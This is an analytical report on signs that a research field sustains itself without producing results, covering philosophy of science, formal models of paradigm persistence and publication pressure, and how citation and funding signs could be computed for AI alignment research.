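# Warning signs that a research community sustains itself without producing results, and which of them can be computed for AI alignment

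## What it means for a field to sustain itself without producing results

A research field is both a body of knowledge and a community of people who make their living from it. A community that is good at recruiting students, filling journals, running conferences and winning grants can last for generations whether or not its members discover anything. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers, chemists and statisticians have tried to describe what goes wrong in fields that survive without producing findings, and how an outsider could notice. The symptoms that critics propose include citations that stay inside the field, a lack of outside interest in its results, journals and conferences that the field runs for itself, effects that shrink as studies accumulate, and money that comes mostly from one funder.

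In this report, a field is *self-sustaining* if it can replace its members, publish its work and renew its funding whether or not it produces results. It is *unproductive* if, over a stated period, it produces no results that survive independent checking and no solutions that anyone can use. The period matters because any field would count as unproductive over a short enough one.

Whether a research community lasts and whether it produces results are separate questions. Newtonian astronomy did both. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 radio talk, the philosopher Imre Lakatos emphasized Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory and a short stretch of a comet's path to predict that the comet would return. Lakatos said Halley predicted the return to the minute, but Halley named only the year, 1758, which was still impressive. The comet returned after Newton and Halley had both died, and astronomers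 were still looking for it.

Gregor Mendel's work on heredity produced results but could not sustain itself. He published in 1866 and founded no school, and biologists took up his rules only in 1900. Henry Bauer, in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct (nor is it pathological)*, groups him with Alfred Wegener, the proponent of continental drift, as scientists whose contemporaries ignored them for about four decades.

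Polywater had neither property. In the 1960s Soviet chemists reported that water condensing in very thin tubes turned into a thick liquid that boiled at around 300 degrees Celsius, and laboratories around the world began studying it. In *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992), the chemist Denis Rousseau recalls putting his own sweat in a spectrometer after a game of handball and getting a spectrum strikingly like polywater's. The liquid was organic contamination, and nearly all research on polywater stopped once he published this.

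The usual example of a field that sustains itself without producing results is parapsychology, the experimental study of telepathy and similar powers. It has had journals and a professional association for decades, but on the majority view its researchers have found no effect that sceptical laboratories can reproduce. Bauer, who is much more sympathetic to the field than most, observes that support for it shows no sign of dwindling.

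### Standards for calling a field unproductive

Most of the vocabulary comes from Lakatos, who judged *research programmes*. A research programme is a sequence of theories that share a hard core of claims nobody in the programme will give up, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that can be adjusted when predictions fail. If a planet strays from its predicted orbit, a Newtonian keeps the theory of gravitation and looks for another body pulling on the planet. Lakatos accepted such adjustments, but he judged them by whether they predicted anything new.

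The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a research programme as *progressive* when each new theory predicts facts that neither its predecessor nor any rival predicted, and some of those predictions come true. A programme is *degenerating* when it makes no new predictions or the ones it makes keep failing. Its theory then changes only after the fact, to accommodate results that others found. Lakatos's favourite example was Marxism. Marxists expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia instead, they came up with an explanation afterwards.

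The novelty requirement needed revision almost immediately. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century before Einstein's theory explained it, so on a strict reading the theory got no credit for the explanation. Lakatos's collaborator Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should count as long as nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. This rule correctly credits Einstein's theory, but to apply it a judge has to know what the founders were trying to explain as well as what they predicted, and nobody can look up the founders' aims in a database.

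Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) shifted the emphasis from making predictions to solving problems. Laudan judged a research tradition by the problems it had solved, weighted by importance, minus its anomalies and conceptual problems. He measured its rate of improvement separately, and thought a high rate could justify working in a tradition even while an older rival had the better total. This standard suits fields that are trying to build something, since a method for keeping aircraft wings from cracking is useful even if it predicts nothing new. But if a field's members set the weights, choose the problems and decide what counts as a solution, they can maintain a high rate of progress by this standard indefinitely.

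In his 1978 paper on why astrology is a pseudoscience, Paul Thagard proposed a test that a discipline fails if it has progressed less than the alternatives over a long period and its practitioners make little effort to fix its problems, compare it with rivals or face contrary evidence. A field without a competitor can't fail this test, and Thagard accepted the odd consequence that astrology became a pseudoscience only when modern psychology began to compete with it.

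John Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005) provides the statistical standard, a *null field* in which every effect studied is truly zero. Suppose that chance alone makes a fraction α of the field's analyses positive, usually 5 percent, and that bias turns a fraction *u* of the remaining analyses into positive reports. The share of positive reports is then α + (1 − α)*u*, which is 5 percent if there is no bias. If the field reports positive results 60 percent of the time, *u* is about 0.58, and the literature contains no other information. In Ioannidis's example, sixty nutrients all appear to raise or lower the risk of some tumour by a modest amount. If none of them does, the reported effects measure the bias of the people studying them.

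A null field is a serious problem for Lakatos, because biased researchers in one can also corroborate their novel predictions. He partly recognised this in his *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, where he granted that imaginative researchers with enough drive would probably find new supporting evidence even for an absurd programme, and that a brilliant school with rich backers might advance any fantastic idea. This didn't worry him much, but it should worry funders more, which is why the definition of "unproductive" counts only results that survive independent checking.

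### No date by which to quit

Suppose a funder accepts that a programme is degenerating. When should the money stop?

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that Lakatos could not say when to give up on a theory. Lakatos wanted to give theories time to show their strength, and to judge them only in the long run. But a bad stretch may be the beginning of a much longer period of advance, so the standard has practical force only with a time limit. Any limit is open to the same argument for patience: if waiting was reasonable until now, "why not wait a little longer?" So either nobody knows when to apply the standard, or it rejects programmes that would have recovered, which was Lakatos's own complaint against cruder standards.

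Lakatos replied by separating appraisal from advice. On his view, the philosopher judges how research programmes have performed but does not tell scientists what to work on. Scientists can honestly stay in a degenerating programme and try to turn it around, provided that the record is public, and new programmes deserve lenient treatment because they may take decades to get off the ground. He was not consistent, since he also wrote that journal editors should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that foundations should refuse them money, which sounds a lot like advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's surviving letters and calls the matter an open problem.

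Judging a research programme to be degenerating can mislead funders. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn documented large rises in IQ between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's paper would have stopped funding the researchers whose programme later did better.

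Feyerabend seems right that no stopping date follows from the standard. But a funder with a finite budget still has to stop somewhere, and the date it chooses reflects how long it can afford to wait, given what else the money could buy. The part of Lakatos's reply that still holds is that researchers should record in advance what they expect to find and publicly track how those predictions turn out.

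### Conditions that look similar

In a 1953 talk, Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, described six symptoms of what he called *pathological science*, "the science of things that aren't so". The size of the effect barely depends on the strength of its cause, and the effect is close to the limit of detection. Its discoverers nevertheless claim great accuracy, propose fantastic theories and answer criticism with improvised excuses. Support rises to roughly half of those involved, then falls to nothing. Rousseau condensed the list and added the trait he thought most important, that the investigator never does the one experiment that could disprove the claim.

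A self-sustaining field may show several of these symptoms, but not the last on Langmuir's list, which is that the field dies out. Polywater research ended after perhaps a decade, which is roughly what should happen when science makes a mistake. Parapsychology hasn't ended, and it is harder to explain what keeps a field like that supplied with people and money, which is the subject of the models of persistence.

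Fraud is also a separate problem, because individuals commit it in particular results, whereas an unproductive field can consist entirely of honest people. Rousseau thinks that most errors in science come from self-delusion and sloppiness and that deliberate fraud is rare. Misconduct also does not prove that a field has no real results. Bauer concedes that Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, the chemists who announced cold fusion, altered their reported radiation measurements, but he points out that this leaves open whether their cells produced the excess heat.

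Wrongly accusing a field of sustaining itself without producing results does the most damage when the field is young or slow. A young field has few results because it has had little time, while a slow field has had plenty of time but is working on a hard problem. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift against the farther ones over the year, but astronomers didn't detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published in 1543. Judged on that problem alone, Copernican astronomy was a failure throughout that time. But its members kept discovering other things, some of them by accident while looking for the shift. James Bradley, for example, was looking for it in the 1720s when he discovered the aberration of starlight. By-products like this, which people outside the project can check, are probably the best evidence that a field is slow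 rather than stuck. A young field may not have any yet, in which case it's too early to tell whether it is stuck.

### Bauer's objection

Bauer, a former electrochemist, thinks the exercise is hopeless, at least when it starts from how scientists behave. He argues that the people in the notorious cases worked the same way when they were wrong as when they were right. René Blondlot, who announced a new radiation called N-rays in 1903, detected them by judging the brightness of faint lights by eye. This was a terrible method for N-rays, and when an American visitor, Robert Wood, secretly removed a prism that the measurement depended on, the readings continued as before. But Blondlot had earned praise for his work on the speed of X-rays using the same method. Langmuir's symptoms also appear in accepted science. High-energy physicists look for effects at the edge of detection, makers of atomic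 clocks claim extraordinary accuracy, and cosmologists propose fantastic theories. Cranks persist despite failed experiments, but Bauer notes that the same stubbornness preceded the discovery of messenger RNA.

Much of Bauer's argument is convincing, but it is weakest on polywater, where he excuses the researchers by saying that no available method could detect the impurities responsible. Rousseau, who did the chemistry, found samples that were up to 60 percent sodium. He also reports that a Soviet colleague had found heavy organic contamination in 25 samples years earlier, and that the leading proponent, Boris Derjaguin, insisted that only those 25 were contaminated. So contemporaries could have seen a difference in conduct if they had read the obscure journal that published the analysis.

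Still, a warning sign that relies on spotting poor scientific practice will also flag many good scientists. The five proposed signs concern a community's citations, venues, results and money, so Bauer's case histories don't refute them directly, but another of his objections applies to them. Langmuir assumed that a sudden boom and bust in publications marks a pathological field, and Bauer replies that nobody had measured what normal growth looks like. He suspects that high-temperature superconductivity had the same boom and bust. Each of the five signs likewise needs a baseline from healthy fields before anyone can call a number abnormal.

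### What a warning sign is

A *warning sign* is a proxy for productivity, used when nobody can judge productivity directly. An outsider can measure it from existing records, such as reference lists or grant databases, without repeating the experiments or mastering the theory.

A warning sign's *sensitivity* is the fraction of unproductive fields that show it, and its *false alarm rate* is the fraction of productive fields that do. A crude example is whether a field holds its own conferences. Cold fusion researchers had separate conferences within a year or two of the first announcement, and parapsychologists and homeopaths have theirs, so the sign's sensitivity is high. But crystallographers also have their own conferences, as does nearly every productive speciality, so the sign is worthless. How much a sign should change anyone's mind depends on both quantities and on how common unproductive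 fields are, and it can be calculated once there are test cases.

### Alignment research, and the fields to test the signs on

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. In experimental work, researchers train models on human judgements of their answers, look inside neural networks for the computations behind a behaviour, or try to supervise systems whose work is too difficult for a person to check. Other work is closer to mathematics or philosophy. People in the field usually divide it into *research agendas*, which are groups of projects that share a problem, a method and an account of why the work would help. The account matters because two teams may run similar experiments on the same model for different reasons, and one of the reasons may be bad.

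Funders of AI alignment want warning signs because the results they pay for are hard to observe. A laboratory can check today whether a technique makes a current model behave better on some test. But nobody can check whether it will still work on systems much more capable than the people overseeing them until such systems exist, and by then a mistake could do great harm. The decades of leniency that Lakatos allowed research programmes are also hard to grant to work that may have a deadline. The people best placed to judge an agenda are mostly the people working on it. This makes citation counts and grant records attractive, which is a good reason to test them first on fields whose outcome is known.

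Parapsychology is one case, with long-lived institutions and disputed effects. Homeopathy treats patients with substances diluted so far that often not one molecule remains, and it has its own journals, colleges and industry. Cold fusion began in 1989, when Fleischmann and Pons claimed nuclear fusion at room temperature in an electrochemical cell, and a small community kept working on it after most physicists had left. Cardiac stem cell research grew from claims in 2001 that transplanted cells could regrow damaged heart muscle. In 2018, Harvard Medical School and an affiliated hospital called for the retraction of 31 papers from a leading laboratory. Neural networks before 2012 are included to test whether the signs wrongly flag a field that later succeeds. Much of the AI profession had dismissed them more than once before one won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

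## How a community can persist while its results are wrong or empty

A research field can hold on to wrong results for decades even if everyone in it is honest. Senior scientists decide who joins them, and they tend to prefer candidates who think the way they do. Laboratories that publish more also train more of the next generation. In formal models, either process alone can be enough to lead a field away from the truth.

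### Senior scientists who prefer their own school

In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, the economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) imagine a field split between two schools with different paradigms. One paradigm describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and keep it for life. Each student then applies for tenure, a permanent post, and a randomly chosen senior scientist decides the case. Students who get tenure train students of their own, and the rest leave. So the school whose students get tenure more often gradually takes over.

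Research quality depends partly on the paradigm and partly on skill and luck, so even unbiased evaluators make mistakes. Let α be the probability that they reject a candidate from the better school, and β the probability that they accept one from the worse school. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β, the probability that evaluators reject a candidate from the worse school, the field's *power*, by analogy with a statistical test. Power is always higher than α because the better paradigm leads to better work on average.

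Bias enters as a number ε. Evaluators from the better school go easy on their own candidates and are hard on the others, which multiplies both error rates by 1 − ε. Evaluators from the worse school do the same for their side, which multiplies both error rates by 1 + ε. The worse paradigm can survive if

1 − β < α + ε/(1 + ε)

and if the better school's share of senior posts starts below the threshold

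σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β)ε)].

If power is above the limit, the better paradigm wins no matter how few supporters it starts with. It also wins whenever ε is zero. Milton Friedman had this case in mind when he argued that a lack of experiments slows the weeding out of false theories but doesn't prevent it.

Suppose that unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 60 percent of the better school's candidates and 50 percent of the worse school's, so that α is 0.4 and β is 0.5, and that ε is 0.2. Power is then 0.5, below the limit of 0.567, and the threshold share is 22 percent. If the better school holds 10 percent of the senior posts, its candidates have a 68 percent chance with an evaluator from their own school but only 52 percent with one from the other. Nine evaluators in ten come from the other school, so the overall rate is 53.6 percent. The worse school's candidates have a 40 percent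 chance with an evaluator from the better school and 60 percent with one from their own, or 58 percent overall. The better school therefore shrinks, although its research is better and its rivals are no more biased than it is. It would have grown if it had held 30 percent of the posts.

Entomologists in Chicago saw something similar in the 1950s and 1960s when they put two species of flour beetle in a jar. One species always died out, but not always the one that did worse alone, because the beetles eat eggs and prefer those of the other species.

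The shift is slow, though. In a field of constant size with thirty-year senior careers, the better school in this example would take roughly 240 years to fall from 10 percent of the posts to 5 percent. Even if ε were 0.5, it would take about 55 years. So the model explains how a wrong paradigm stays in place more convincingly than how it takes over.

A rise in power can rescue the better school, and in the example a rise from 0.5 to about 0.54 is enough. Akerlof and Michaillat think this happened in astronomy, where Copernicus had few converts until telescopes showed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus. In medicine, good evidence existed but had no effect on who became a surgeon. In 1961 George Crile published matched statistics from the Cleveland Clinic in which radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than much smaller operations. Surgeons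 still used it in 86 percent of breast cancer operations in 1968, and trainees qualified by showing that they could perform it. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981.

Akerlof and Michaillat picked these cases to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured α, β or ε in any of them. They also cite a study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues of fields in which a star scientist died prematurely. The star's collaborators published much less afterwards, while outsiders published more, and their work drew many citations. That fits a bias towards one's own school, though the collaborators might also have published less simply because they had lost a colleague.

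The assumption that nobody ever changes sides is harder to defend. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), a paper in economic theory, argues that a great deal of evidence contradicts models of learning in which people keep one wrong model forever. Most polywater researchers, for example, gave up on polywater once they learned about the contamination. The assumption seems safer for surgeons who have spent years learning one operation.

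Akerlof and Michaillat note that the same process could work through journals and grants, because people who get published or funded go on to review others. So the model predicts dedicated venues, where the reviewers come from one school, and by extension funder concentration, if a dominant funder takes its advice from one school. But it predicts the same for healthy fields. If the better school in the example holds 90 percent of the posts, its candidates get tenure 66 percent of the time and its rivals' candidates 42 percent. That gap of 24 points in favour of the dominant school shrinks to about 4 points when the worse school holds 90 percent, so an outsider who measured only how strongly each field favours its own candidates would wrongly conclude that the healthy field was the unhealthy one.

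### Laboratories that publish more by taking less care

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, leave out rival schools and look at research methods. Their simulation has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and publish new findings only if they are positive. Each laboratory has a power *W*, which here means its chance of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100. Effort prevents false positives but takes time. A laboratory wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability

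*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

and starts a new investigation at each time step with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. If power is 0.8 and the laboratory does only new research, the formulas give these figures:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | True findings among them | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 5 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 6 | 69% |
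| 1 | 67% | 68 | 8 | 88% |

The most careless laboratory publishes more than eight times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it tests more hypotheses, but readers cannot tell which eight of its 68 papers report them.

At each time step, the simulation draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the highest score founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes. The score depends mainly on publications. All laboratories start with an effort of 75, and none of them cheats or changes its methods to publish more. But laboratories that happen to put in less effort have more descendants, so average effort falls until it reaches its minimum, where the literature is close to that of a null field.

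Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether replication could stop the decline, under assumptions that favored it. Journals accepted every replication, and each one earned half as much credit as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Replication slowed the decline, but effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications.

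In a simpler version of the simulation, without evolution, careful laboratories could do better on average than careless ones once replication was common enough. But the highest scores went to careless laboratories that got lucky, either because their findings were true or because nobody checked them. If most jobs and students go to the top performers, their methods will keep spreading. Smaldino and McElreath think that to prevent this, other laboratories would have to replicate every published study several times.

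In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description, without the original code and before the original authors joined the project. The main result held up, but one figure did not. The 2016 paper had reported that when laboratories could evolve their own rate of replication, the rate rose slowly to about 8 percent, but because of a coding error the simulation did not use those rates. In the corrected version, replications grew to nearly 100 percent of all studies and then declined, while the false-positive rate still climbed to 0.67. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a published correction and kept their conclusions.

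Replications spread because journals accepted them whatever the outcome and laboratories could do them carelessly. So a field can publish many replications without checking its work properly.

Of the five warning signs, this model is most relevant to effects that shrink over time, although its hypotheses are either true or false and have no effect sizes. Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, so later, larger studies should find smaller effects. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* describes a related model by Higginson and Munafò, in which researchers do best for their careers by chasing new results in small studies with only 10 to 40 percent statistical power. But effects shrink only if later studies are better than early ones, and in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation they get worse, so a field in which everyone has become careless may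 show no decline in effect sizes.

### Whether publication pressure has to ruin a field

The decline depends on the simulation's rules for laboratories and journals. For instance, its journals never publish a negative result on a new hypothesis. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) uses a follow-up model to examine how common or prestigious negative results would have to be to counter the decline, and concludes that such reforms can impede it. Some journals already accept papers based on the research plan, before anyone knows the results, and these papers report negative results much more often than the general literature.

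*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) makes a more basic criticism. In the original simulation, laboratories pick hypotheses at random. Stewart and Plotkin let them spend effort on theory, which raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 1 percent to as much as 25 percent. The field then has two stable states. In one, laboratories make little effort and confirm everything, as before. In the other, they work hard and report few false positives. This second state is stable because a laboratory that cuts its effort picks worse hypotheses and has fewer positive results to publish.

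Giving every laboratory hypotheses with a 25 percent chance of being true doesn't help. Effort collapses just as it does with bad hypotheses, because laboratories no longer gain anything by thinking about which ones to test. Replication alone doesn't help either, but a fixed rate of it makes the good state easier to reach in a field that already has useful theory. The bad state remains stable in all fields as long as a new finding is rewarded more than a replication. The same pressure to publish can therefore produce good or bad science, depending on where a field starts and whether researchers can use its theory to tell promising hypotheses from hopeless ones.

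The evidence from real science is mixed. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve in fifty years despite constant complaints from statisticians. That is a poor record, but it doesn't test the simulation directly. In the simulation, effort falls while power stays fixed or rises. Power there means a laboratory's whole ability to detect true effects, which can be high even when its samples are small.

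In *More Papers, Not More Output*, Leibel (2026) used the records of more than 200,000 early-career researchers in five areas of science, engineering and health to test whether researchers publish more than they used to. Those who started in the early 2010s had their names on 22 to 46 percent more papers than those who started in the late 1990s, but they also had many more co-authors. When Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per person had stayed flat or fallen.

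An earlier study of careers that began between 1900 and 1998 also found no rise in adjusted output, which counts against defending the model by saying that selection had already had its effect before the 1990s. At least in these sciences, there is little support for the simple story that each generation cuts more corners to write more papers. However, Leibel didn't measure the quality of the papers and left out psychology and the other social sciences, where the worry about low statistical power began.

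*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies this kind of model to AI research and lets both authors and reviewers adapt, to find out when reviewers' choices reinforce bad habits. This model is also theoretical, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

### Why fifty studies can count as two

People in a mistaken field often have seemingly good reason to be confident, because many of their colleagues have found the same thing. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, explain why this agreement can be very weak evidence. Researchers who work closely together come to share data, methods, assumptions and even staff. When one confirms another's finding, the agreement may come from what they share rather than from the thing they are studying. Their confidence grows with each confirmation, but an outsider with different methods might find nothing.

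The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that *n* studies of equal precision measure the same quantity and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. Averaging the studies cancels the errors that are peculiar to each one but not the errors they share. The average is then only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent studies. With 50 studies and *r* = 0.5, this is 50/25.5, or about two. A thousand more studies of the same kind would hardly help, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*. One outside study with unrelated errors would add a full unit, which is slightly more than the last 49 inside studies added between them. If *r* is only 0.1, the 50 studies count for about eight and a half.

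Nobody can find *r* by checking how well the studies agree, because an error they all share shifts their results together and doesn't change the differences between them. Fifty studies might agree because they are right or because they use the same faulty instrument. To tell which, someone has to measure the same thing in a different way.

This is a reason to look at citation insularity and uptake by other fields. If a community builds mostly on its own work, its errors probably have more in common, and Duede and Evans cite evidence that centralised communities replicate less well. If results depend on a shared set-up, people who try to use them elsewhere will probably fail and eventually stop trying.

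But Duede and Evans also argue that scientists need this closeness. A researcher who neither understands a colleague's methods nor knows their reputation has no good reason to trust the result. Specialists must agree on problems and standards before they can judge each other's work. As a result, the outsiders least likely to share a difficult field's errors are often the least able to repeat its experiments, and a sound field may wait a long time for outside confirmation.

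## Where an alignment agenda begins and ends, and what records exist

Anyone who wants to calculate a warning sign must first decide which papers and people belong to the field. The signs are ratios, such as the fraction of a field's references that go to its own papers or the fraction of its funding that comes from its largest funder. Moving the boundary can change both the numerator and the denominator. Alignment research has no agreed boundary, and its individual agendas are even harder to separate from one another.

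### The same citations inside three boundaries

Suppose machine learning consists of one alignment agenda, the rest of alignment research, and everything else, and that its papers contain 100,000 references in total. The table uses invented numbers to show where those references go.

| References from | To the agenda | To the rest of alignment | To the rest of machine learning | To other fields | Total |
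|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda | 150 | 350 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |
| The rest of alignment | 100 | 3,900 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| The rest of machine learning | 50 | 950 | 70,100 | 18,900 | 90,000 |

The intra-field citation share is 15 percent (150 of 1,000) if the field is the agenda, 45 percent (4,500 of 10,000) if it is alignment research as a whole, and 80 percent (80,000 of 100,000) if it is machine learning. A larger field has more papers of its own to cite, so its share tends to be higher even if its members are no more inward-looking. A share of 45 percent therefore means little until it is compared with the shares of other fields of about the same size, with boundaries drawn in the same way.

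Measured uptake from outside falls as the boundary widens. In this example, machine learning papers cite the agenda 300 times. Half of those citations come from outside the agenda, but only a sixth come from outside alignment research. Both figures are correct, so the agenda's defenders could quote the first and its critics the second.

### Keywords, language models and trained classifiers

The easiest way to draw a boundary is to search for keywords. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) compares AI safety with AI ethics, which deals with bias, fairness and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant.

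A filter like this includes papers that happen to share the field's vocabulary and misses papers that describe the same problem in other words. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice, so their data contain nothing from projects that never reached a conference. The filter also separates papers much more cleanly than people. Fewer than 10 percent of the papers matched both keyword lists, but 51 percent of the authors with two or more papers counted as mixed.

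*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model instead of keywords to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 as AI safety. The model's instructions put fairness in a separate category, along with most work on reliability and explanation. The survey omits workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, which its authors say make up a large part of safety research. They recommend reading it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research.

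The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trained a classifier for the same purpose. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and their labels matched the staff's only 75 percent of the time, so people also have trouble deciding which articles are relevant to AI safety.

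In testing, the classifier found 79.8 percent of the articles that people had marked as safety research, and 73.1 percent of its tags were correct. The published scores imply that roughly three in ten test articles were about safety, but the classifier tags only about 2 percent of AI articles in the full corpus, so its error rates there could be quite different.

ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts research as AI safety if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal adverse side effects in real use. This includes work on bias, explainability and robustness to noisy data. The definition excludes research agendas and is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem or define questions for later work. It therefore probably leaves out much of *agent foundations*, which tries to define notions such as agency and goals mathematically, because the main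 contribution of these papers is often a better way to frame a problem.

Under this definition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023. The conference survey found 215 from 2019 to 2023. Much of the gap is because the survey covers only three conferences, but the definitions also differ. A prominent cluster in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* is about gender bias, which Roytburg and Miller would put on the ethics side of their divide.

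ETO can't release its whole corpus because some of the data is commercially licensed. But CSET has published the classifier's labels for English-language works since 2010 in OpenAlex, an open database of research, so an outsider could calculate a citation share for AI safety. The labels don't distinguish one kind of safety research from another, so they would not help with a single agenda.

### Canons and clusters

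Another approach is to begin with a canon of important papers and follow the citations. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) supplemented a database search this way, using 11 influential papers to find another 117. The method is good at finding work that a keyword search would miss. But it selects papers because citations connect them to the canon, so the resulting collection will look more inward-looking than the field is. It also tends to miss people who work on the same problem without citing its founders, whom a study of insularity most needs to find.

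A computer can also draw the boundaries by finding groups of papers that cite each other heavily. Cunningham and Greene (2024) did this for research on explainable AI in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*. Their algorithm lets a paper belong to several groups, which suits alignment research, where one experiment may serve more than one agenda. The groups depend on the algorithm's settings, so they chose the settings that gave the ten largest groups the best "fitness", which is the fraction of citations to or from a group's papers that are between two papers in the group.

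This is very close to the intra-field citation share, so using these groups to test whether a field is insular would partly measure the rule that created them. Because Cunningham and Greene were studying how knowledge flows between groups, it made sense for them to concentrate on large, established topics and give less weight to small, isolated ones. The same choice would be a serious problem for alignment, since a small, isolated group of papers may be what a funder is worried about.

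### The peer-reviewed field and the forum field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh drew most of their corpus from Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research. They searched for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and terms for the stages of a system's life, such as design or deployment. This produced 2,666 papers. They read these and the 117 from the canon, and kept 383, dropping papers that gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to a narrow use.

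The field Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe looks a lot like ordinary engineering. The largest group of papers is about noise and outliers in data. The smallest is about undesirable behaviour, and includes work on whether an AI system would let people correct it. They conclude that AI safety extends older traditions of technical safety and shouldn't be equated with concern about human extinction.

That seems a fair description of the peer-reviewed literature up to November 2023, the date of their search. They acknowledge that their corpus leaves out most preprints, much company research and all discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where alignment researchers publish and argue. The choice of sources nearly determines how much researchers appear to depend on dedicated venues, because a corpus without the forums can't show that anyone depends on them, and a list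 compiled mainly from the forums will probably show that nearly everyone does.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has the most detailed list that draws on the forums. According to its *Methodology*, its compilers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts about AI, and links from newsletters, conferences and Twitter. The list extends beyond the forums because it includes papers from arXiv, the open archive where most AI researchers post papers before peer review, but it could easily miss a paper by an academic who uses none of those three search terms.

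The search produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model discarded the irrelevant ones and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The authors then checked and reclassified these by hand because the automatic steps had missed things. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and includes about 800 links. Ten colleagues reviewed the draft, and the authors then asked 50 safety researchers to look at the parts they knew best. On the same schedule, a 2026 edition would not be due before the end of the year.

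The review sorts this work into roughly 70 agendas. It can group work by a similar method, a similar aim or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". This definition is looser than one requiring a shared problem, method and account of why the work would help, but it probably better matches how researchers use the word. A paper can appear under several agendas, so adding up their outputs would count some papers more than once.

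A typical entry has a short description, a theory of change, some names, an estimate of full-time staff and a list of outputs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers attempts to apply simple tools for inspecting a model's internals to specific safety problems, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. The entry lists ten people and three outputs, and gives an estimate of 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent staff. One output has 35 authors and another is a forum post. The staffing range alone makes any figure for papers per person uncertain by a factor of two, and the three outputs may not be everything these people produced.

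Some entries also mention who funds the work, but the list doesn't collate public funding figures. Its compilers searched for critiques through forum links and Google Scholar. They found technical critiques "somewhat rare" and thought their own coverage was probably poor, so an agenda with no listed critique may have critiques that the search missed. The list also contains mistakes. After publication, a reader reported that three outputs in one entry had working links but titles that matched no real work, and that a critique listed there did not seem to exist.

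The authors tried automated clustering as an alternative to this manual work, but report that "it wasn't very good". They also asked an AI system to rebuild the list of agendas from the papers, with similarly disappointing results. They expect that the field will eventually become too large to list manually, since they think it is growing by about 20 percent a year.

Link counts from successive editions of the review are not a reliable measure of that growth. They rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the review reports that the search also became more thorough. The 2025 edition also split some agendas and merged others, so anyone tracking one agenda over several years would have to re-sort the older papers.

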